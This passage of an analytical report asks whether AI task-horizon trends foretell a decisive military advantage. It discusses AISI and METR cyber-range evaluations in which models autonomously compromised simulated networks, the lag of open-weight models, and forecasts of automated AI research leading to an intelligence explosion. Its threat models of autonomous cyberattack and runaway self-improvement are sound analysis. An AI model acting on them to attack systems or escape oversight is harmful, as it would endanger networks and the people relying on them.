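| April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model, and AISI reports that it is the first to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones |
| 8 May 2026 | METR puts the 50% horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more |
| May 2026 | AISI reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation in 3 of 10 |

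AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Extending the trend from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives an 80% horizon for April 2026 of about 28 minutes with the eight-month doubling time, or about 40 minutes with the 4.7-month doubling time. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so the trend for the best models may have been higher, perhaps 80 minutes by April. Eight hours is still six times as long, which is a year of progress at the faster rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, did almost as well. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

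An outsider would have been even further off, because AISI had made its faster estimate internally and the eight-month figure was the one in circulation. DIGIT, a technology news site, repeated that figure in its report on AISI's findings.

The Last Ones offers a second check. It is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three extrapolations from models released in February 2026 give very different dates for a 50% horizon of that length:

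| Starting point | Doubling time | 20-hour horizon expected |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, Opus 4.6: 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | May 2027 |
| Lyptus, larger token budget: 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | July 2026 |
| METR, Opus 4.6: 12 hours | 131 days | May 2026 |

METR's general software horizon gives the best forecast. This is partly luck, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Still, a government that had relied on a cyber-specific trend instead would have been worse prepared.

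METR's result for Mythos Preview, a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", did not show how surprising the model was. The software trend implied about 17 hours for April, so the result is compatible with either the trend or a far larger jump. The result also came about a month after the announcement, by which time AISI had already demonstrated the model's abilities more directly.

Real-world events also gave some warning. According to AgentLab's summary, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 an espionage campaign in which its model Claude had automated 80–90% of the operations. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. These cases showed that the ability was already useful outside tests, but not when the next jump would come. Similarly, the trends suggested that agents would probably manage a day or more of expert cyber work within a year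 or so, but nobody could have predicted from them that this would happen in April.

### From an exercise to an operation

A cyber range is a network that researchers build for an exercise. The Last Ones is an easy range, with no defenders and a route that AISI deliberately left open. Its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to "hold for a lot longer".

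GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt. A range scored only as solved or failed can therefore go from zero to complete success within one generation, which makes it a coincident indicator at best. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning. On The Last Ones, AISI can see weaker models getting further into the attack before any of them finishes it. But AISI can't always tell whether a model stops because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

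**Live defenders.** Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and in a real network with people watching, each of those hours would give the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the defenders' advantages that they can observe their own networks and that attacks take time.

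**Unknown networks.** The range was small and had no real users or cloud services. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also notes that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks are larger and messier, so an attacker has more possible weaknesses to find but also more to search through and misunderstand.

In September, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, and the results were less one-sided than those from Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol's rates on the easy, medium and hard challenges were 14%, 15% and 17%. Estimating a horizon requires success rates that fall steadily as tasks get harder, and Irregular's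 results do not show that pattern below the Elite level.

A model with a true success rate of only 78% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs. Suppose a state had to disable ten separate command networks at once, with independent chances on each. It would succeed on all ten 8% of the time if its success rate per network were 78%, and 90% of the time if it were 99%. AISI would need hundreds of runs to distinguish 99% from, say, 97%, and those runs would all still be on the same simulated network.

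A failed attack can also provoke retaliation, a risk that models don't face on a cyber range. Kevin Mandia, a veteran of the security industry, told reporters in April that fear of the US government's response would probably keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Better models do not remove that fear unless they also make the attacker harder to identify or the victim unable to respond.

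A cyber horizon measures the work needed to reach a goal once, but not the work needed to maintain the result. The models completed Zero Energy when they gained administrative control of one part of the network. To decide a conflict, an attacker would have to keep the opponent's systems out of action for as long as the opponent could otherwise resist, even as engineers restored them from backups or switched to other equipment.

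OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a horizon for its most serious cyber rating, "Critical". One way for a model to qualify is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, and AISI considers its own results consistent with it. The definition describes what a government fears better than a horizon in hours does. But the rating shows only that a model has met the threshold, and even a model that has met it may be unable to defeat an alert opponent.

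The exercises are still relevant. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerabilities and attacks in October in which AI played a significant part. Those events show that cyber ability can do real damage well before it is decisive.

### How long would a lead in cyber last?

A laboratory can restrict access to a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones therefore limits how long the leader can keep a given cyber ability to itself. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to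 16 October 2026.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus put the lag of an earlier model, GLM-5, at 5.7 months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The methods differ, so the slightly longer lag in October does not show that the gap has begun to widen. Across all subjects, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

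If cyber horizons double every 4.7 to 5.7 months, a lag of six to seven months means that the leader's horizon is two to three times as long as the best open model's. This ratio could last indefinitely if both sides improved at the same rate, but the leader would have exclusive use of any particular ability for only about half a year. A state that wanted to exploit that ability would have to act within that time, against defenders who might already be using other closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses. A two- or threefold advantage could matter a great deal in one attack, but no evidence shows that it would overcome a nuclear-armed state's resistance.

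The true lead could be longer, because laboratories have internal models that outsiders cannot test. Barry's estimate also doesn't show that open models have matched the jump in April, since six or seven months before October is only March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Developers can also withhold weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety work.

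The lead could also be shorter, since a rival state may have closed models that are better than anything it lets others download. Cost is unlikely to hold rivals back. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the debate about who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. That goes too far if a few months are enough to repair the most important systems, but restricting access cannot by itself produce a lasting lead.

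### Biology, military planning and physical operations

No published horizon series exists for biological weapons work, military planning or physical military operations.

In biology, AISI tests models' scientific knowledge and whether they help non-experts succeed at laboratory work. DIGIT reports that models now outperform PhD-level researchers on the knowledge tests and help novices do laboratory work that was previously beyond them. The studies of novices measure how much AI improves people's performance, whereas a task horizon measures what an AI agent can do on its own. Human working time is also an awkward scale for biology, because an experiment may need an hour of work and then a week of waiting for cells to grow, however fast the worker is.

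Military planning lacks a reliable way to score results. An evaluator could time a staff of officers preparing a plan and give an agent the same task, but the score would depend on judges' opinions or on the assumptions built into a war game. Armed forces may have tested agents this way privately, but they have published nothing that would let an outsider calculate a doubling time.

Physical operations also depend on equipment and supply. A task horizon for the software that directs drones would not measure how many drones a state has, how quickly it can replace them or whether they work when an enemy jams their signals. Factories and stockpiles may limit the state long after the software is good enough.

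Nobody has published a measurement of how far AI lags in military planning or how fast it is improving there, so forecasts of decisive military capability have to rely on a trend from software or cybersecurity. This is risky because METR found large differences between fields.

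## Could longer horizons lead to a jump through automated AI research?

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, which are also the work of building AI. Agents that could do enough of this work would speed up AI progress in general, including in fields such as military planning that have no horizon series. This is the main reason to connect a software trend with decisive capability. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is uncertain how large the effect is and whether it will become self-reinforcing.

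In this argument, agents take over research tasks, the laboratory improves its models faster, and the better models take over more of the research. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating until the laboratory has superintelligence, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion.

Faster research could also turn a lead that is too small to matter today into a decisive one. If a laboratory six months ahead of a rival starts working at ten times the old pace and the rival does not, its next six months would add the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace.

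### From a horizon to a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the forecasting method behind the scenario, a forecaster picks a task horizon long enough for agents to replace human programmers, extrapolates the trend to that length, and adds time for the gap between benchmark tasks and real engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the target an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding.

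The table starts from GPT-6 Astra, which has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and, judging by the ratios for earlier models, an 80% horizon of around ten hours. It shows when the 80% horizon would reach three possible targets, counting from November 2026 and taking a working year as 2,000 hours. The last column adds Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work, which may well be too large.

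| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 3.6 months, with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2029 | February 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year | May 2031 | March 2029 | September 2030 |
| Three years | April 2032 | August 2029 | March 2031 |

The dates span more than four years, and forecasters have no measurement for choosing among the rows. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

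AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a separate method to estimate how long it would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence. It divides the path into milestones. For each milestone, it estimates how long people would need to reach the next one without AI, and how many times faster research would go with AI at that level. If people would need ten years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about a year. According to a December 2025 disclaimer, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

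Progress was at first slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%.

By August 2026, the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. If that quantity doubled every six months, an uplift of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9.

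This avoids having to choose a required horizon, but uplift is hard to measure. In METR's early 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a follow-up study gave no reliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. METR also could not reliably record how long developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once.

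### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that avoids this problem by estimating how fast Anthropic's models are improving instead of how fast its staff work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

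METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range reflects METR's judgment rather than a statistical confidence interval.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

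Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. The unreleased internal models that followed rule this out. But a forum commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well. On that reading, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain.

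METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had proposed two such factors. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it might have used an unusually large amount of compute to train Mythos. The second explanation now looks weaker, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

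Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with most of the other strong evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. If it had moved compute from safety to capabilities, progress could have sped up without help from AI.

A doubled pace does not mean AI does the research by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which is also the main weakness of the software horizon.

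Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

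### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

She measures capability by effective compute, which depends on both hardware and software:

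*effective compute = training compute × software efficiency*

The growth rates of the two factors add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the extra growth. Suppose software previously provided a share *w* of the growth, and overall progress is now *S* times as fast. Software progress must then have sped up by

*1 + (S − 1)/w*

When *S* is 2, this gives 3 if software provided half of the earlier growth and 2.5 if it provided two thirds. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

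Labour is only one input to software progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb–Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics, with equal weight on both inputs:

*software progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½*

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. These multiples depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. They would be about 3 and 5 with a weight of 0.7 on labour, and 10 and 39 with a weight of 0.3.

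Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A laboratory that moves faster for several months uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. She therefore raises the estimate to about ten, though she thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

The result also depends on METR's estimate of the overall pace. If hardware and software contribute equally to progress, labour and experiments have equal weight, and AI is the only cause of the speed-up, a pace of 1.3 requires 2.6 times the labour. A pace of 3 requires 25 times. Both figures leave out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

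Cotra compares tenfold labour in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way and duplicate work. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, which she considers a surprisingly good match.

Other evidence makes such a large number harder to accept. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Models have improved since then, but growth from under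 four times to about ten times in half a year would be remarkable.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. METR's figures imply a similar speed-up of 1.72, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. A speed-up of about this size is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

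They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
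| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can become explosive | during 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this milestone to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

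The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic's staff, so an error in one company's figures would affect several rows. The February date is especially fragile because it comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues have looked into why their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

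None of the simple extrapolations in the table starts from a task horizon. The forecasters who did the most to use task horizons to forecast dates now rely mainly on more direct signs of automated research.

Even if such a system arrived early, it might not give one state a lasting lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US laboratory trained one soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might also get the model weights. China would still need enough compute to run the system on a similar scale.

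### Evidence for a smaller effect

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

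The laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in November. In an interview with Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* (2026), he called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's account. Al Bayan carried the interview in Arabic under the headline "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves". The remark is too vague to outweigh the October data, because it could mean that progress sped up after the October report, or only that AI now does a large share of research that moves at the usual pace.

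At OpenAI, people still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and this remaining human work limits the total speed-up. If agents do a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the speed-up is

*1/(1 − f)*

Automating 80% of the work therefore makes a laboratory at most five times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. That much automation is hard to reconcile with people steering most long tasks, unless steering takes little of their time. It might, because a researcher can redirect an agent in a minute and leave it to work for hours. OpenAI's intervention rate shows how often people stepped in, but it is weak evidence of how much of their day this took.

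METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these ambiguities with a controlled experiment. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

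This compares two models, so it doesn't measure uplift over unaided work. For Fable 5 to provide a tenfold uplift over unaided work, Opus 4.6 would already have to provide about a 5.5-fold uplift, and the pilot doesn't show whether it does. The task also has a clear measure of success and leaves out choosing the research question, so the newer model may help less with a whole project. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff can use stronger internal models than Fable 5.

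The evidence for a real speed-up at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for the tenfold figure. An uplift much smaller than tenfold can still speed up a laboratory's overall progress if the true pace is near the bottom of METR's range, or if labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

### Will the loop accelerate?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will automate research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. His feedback loop has three stages:

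1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More effort produces better AI.

The loop accelerates if each improvement increases research effort by a larger factor than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose that doubling software efficiency gives a laboratory four times as much research labour. With compute fixed and equal weight on labour and compute, total research effort doubles. If the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three quarters as long.

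Compute limits can reverse the result. If the weight on labour were only 0.2, quadrupling labour would increase effort by 32%. The next doubling of efficiency would then take 14% longer than the last, so progress would slow even though the agents were just as good. A loop can also accelerate at first and then stop accelerating once researchers have more good ideas than compute to test them.

In light of METR's findings, Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he did before, because research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown a great deal from about two years' worth of progress on the index. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. The evidence counts against an extreme view, explained in an earlier version of his post, that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster too. It is still compatible with a more moderate view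 that compute limits progress to several times the current pace. Cotra's formula includes no such limit, so her arithmetic cannot test for one.

He has raised his estimate of the third stage a little, because some recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than expected. This kind of update is still needed if AI did not cause the faster progress, because research effort must then be more productive than he thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

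Limited compute could break the loop in several places. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new generation of AI takes months to train. It argues that both can be overcome, since better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A lab that halves the compute needed for each experiment can run twice as many on the same chips.

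That workaround fails if the most valuable algorithms emerge only at larger scales. Davidson notes that researchers might then be unable to find them through many small experiments, however cheap those became. METR found no sign of a serious obstacle in the coming year, which is slight evidence against this problem. However, METR was unsure of this finding, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

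The time each cycle of the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If successive generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. With a minimum of one month per generation, at most 24 would fit. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and 24 large improvements in two years might be more than enough for a decisive lead.

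Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster. In an earlier version, he estimated a speedup of two to three times.

### What a given horizon implies

AI began to speed up research long before horizons reached a month or a year. In May 2026, when METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, the AI Futures Project used an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 in its calculations. By November, when the best horizon was about 40 hours, the figure was 1.7. These comparisons are rough, because the speed-up came partly from internal models and the horizons are from different task suites. Still, a government that waited for a one-year horizon before considering automated research would have missed its beginning.

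A short horizon is stronger evidence against full automation of AI research than a long horizon is for it. An agent that fails half of all one-hour tasks cannot run a research programme by itself, so the horizons of early 2025 were good evidence that full automation was not imminent. A 40-hour horizon does not rule out imminent automation, especially if laboratories can divide large projects into week-long pieces.

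But even a very long task horizon can't establish that a jump will follow. Task horizons don't measure a laboratory's supply of compute for experiments or the difficulty of the next improvement, and METR's verifiable tasks are a poor test of an agent's skill at choosing experiments. In the example above, the same agents, with the same task horizon, produced an accelerating loop when labour had a weight of 0.5 and a slowing one when it had a weight of 0.2.

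## Would the trend look different if a decisive breakthrough were coming?

The trend would probably not look much different. One would expect steady exponential growth in task horizons both if a state were about to gain decisive capability and if AI were spreading slowly through every economy. People who predict one outcome rather than the other disagree mainly about thresholds, adoption, defences and how fast rivals catch up, and the horizon curve measures none of these.

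### AI as a decisive weapon

A sufficiently capable AI system could act as a decisive weapon by being a source of many weapons, rather than a single device like a bomb. In a single year it might help its owner design a cyberattack, track an opponent's missile submarines and improve missile defences. A rival able to counter any one of these might be unable to counter all of them at once. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, responds to this danger by proposing a regime of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the projects involved.

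Software also spreads faster than hardware. A state that designs a better aircraft still has to manufacture it, but it can copy a better model onto all its suitable chips within days. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a regime could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that advanced AI would diffuse slowly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes and disputes Anthropic's claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

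Critics doubt that any lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, that competitors can copy what the leader builds, and that even the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. Four years could be long enough if a monopoly were decisive, but the United States did not overcome Soviet resistance while it alone had the bomb.

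In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). A nuclear test leaves no doubt that the bomb works, and using the bomb has an immediate effect. They don't expect AI to have such a conclusive test or such an immediate effect. They also doubt that a state could keep its AI methods secret, since hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in the private sector.

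### AI as a general-purpose technology

Ding has studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies spread, and found that each took decades. In an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he says that the leading countries of past industrial revolutions were those that spread the newest inventions across their whole economy, not necessarily those that monopolised them. He found the same pattern in armed forces, which electricity changed gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons.

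In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay by describing three stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, and then people and organisations change how they work. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before they showed up in productivity statistics. Although 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, which made its spread seem much faster, that use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

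Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, since the delays come afterwards. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. For example, a small team would not need to retrain an army to use a cyberweapon.

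Ding's evidence covers armed forces, but none of the older technologies could do the research needed to improve itself. He accepts that this might make AI different, and responds by citing an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising agents. An army would have far more to reorganise. But the example is small, and the output of better agents may need less cleaning up.

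### What each expectation predicts for the curve

If AI is becoming a decisive weapon, task horizons could double steadily until agents cross a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. The doubling could also speed up before then, if automated research takes hold. If AI is a general-purpose technology, horizons could double just as steadily, because the argument about adoption sets no limit on how good the best models become. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that methods could improve suddenly.

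Kapoor and Narayanan have also accepted evidence of long horizons without changing their view. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticised the announcement in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that shares its name with Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. They pointed out, for example, that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods.

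The horizon curve could be identical whether or not a decisive breakthrough were coming. Suppose the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours in about July 2028. By then, the leading state's agents could have found a way to disable a rival's command networks, and the rival could have no answer. With the same curve, ministries could still be working out how to certify those agents, while rivals get equivalents a few months later and defenders use them to repair their own networks.

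The gap between benchmarks and real work is more informative about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work, and Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google fits that prediction. The gap is evidence against a rapid transformation of whole economies or armies, but weaker evidence against a narrow weapon, which needs agents to be good at only a few things.

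### How far should the trend move an analyst?

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a probability. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a decisive breakthrough within some period at 20%. The analyst then estimates how likely each of three paths the horizon could take over the next year or two would be, with and without a breakthrough on the way. The numbers are illustrative.

| Horizon growth | Likelihood if a breakthrough is coming | Likelihood if not | Resulting probability of a breakthrough |
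|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same pace | 0.6 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Doubles its pace and stays there | 0.3 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Slows down | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |

For steady growth, the calculation is

*(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%*

Steady growth barely changes the analyst's probability of a breakthrough, because it is nearly as likely whether or not one is coming. A lasting doubling of the pace changes the probability more, but a breakthrough is still less likely than not. With these numbers, a slowdown is the most informative outcome, which suggests that the trend may be more useful for reassurance than for warning.

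The analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Five successive quarters of steady growth share causes, such as growing budgets and similar training methods, so the fifth adds little to the first four. Treating them as independent observations would wrongly raise the probability from 20% to 38%.

Many people would dispute these likelihoods. Someone who expects automated research to produce the breakthrough might put the likelihood of faster growth beforehand at 0.6 instead of 0.3. A doubled pace would then raise the probability of a breakthrough to 60%. By the same reasoning, steady growth should be less likely before a breakthrough than the table assumes. If its likelihood were 0.4, another year on trend would be mild evidence against a breakthrough and lower the probability to 17%.

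A sceptic would object that a doubled pace is more than 10% likely even with no breakthrough coming, because laboratories can speed up horizon growth by training on tasks that programs can check, without coming any closer to defeating a rival. If the figure is 25%, seeing a doubled pace raises the probability that a breakthrough is coming only to 23%.

Recent history partly supports the sceptic. The doubling time has already fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, plausibly because of reinforcement learning. But a breakthrough might still follow, so nobody can yet count the speed-up as a false alarm. An analyst who put the probability of a decisive breakthrough at 20% before the speed-up could therefore defend anything from 23% to 60% today from the same data.

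The starting probability matters as much. Asia Society rejects the premise that there is any threshold to cross, and someone who agreed might start at 2%. If the pace doubled, the likelihoods in the table would raise that probability to only 6%, while someone who started at 50% would reach 75%. The horizon data cannot settle this disagreement because they disagree about what happens after AI becomes highly capable.

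### How much is a lead worth?

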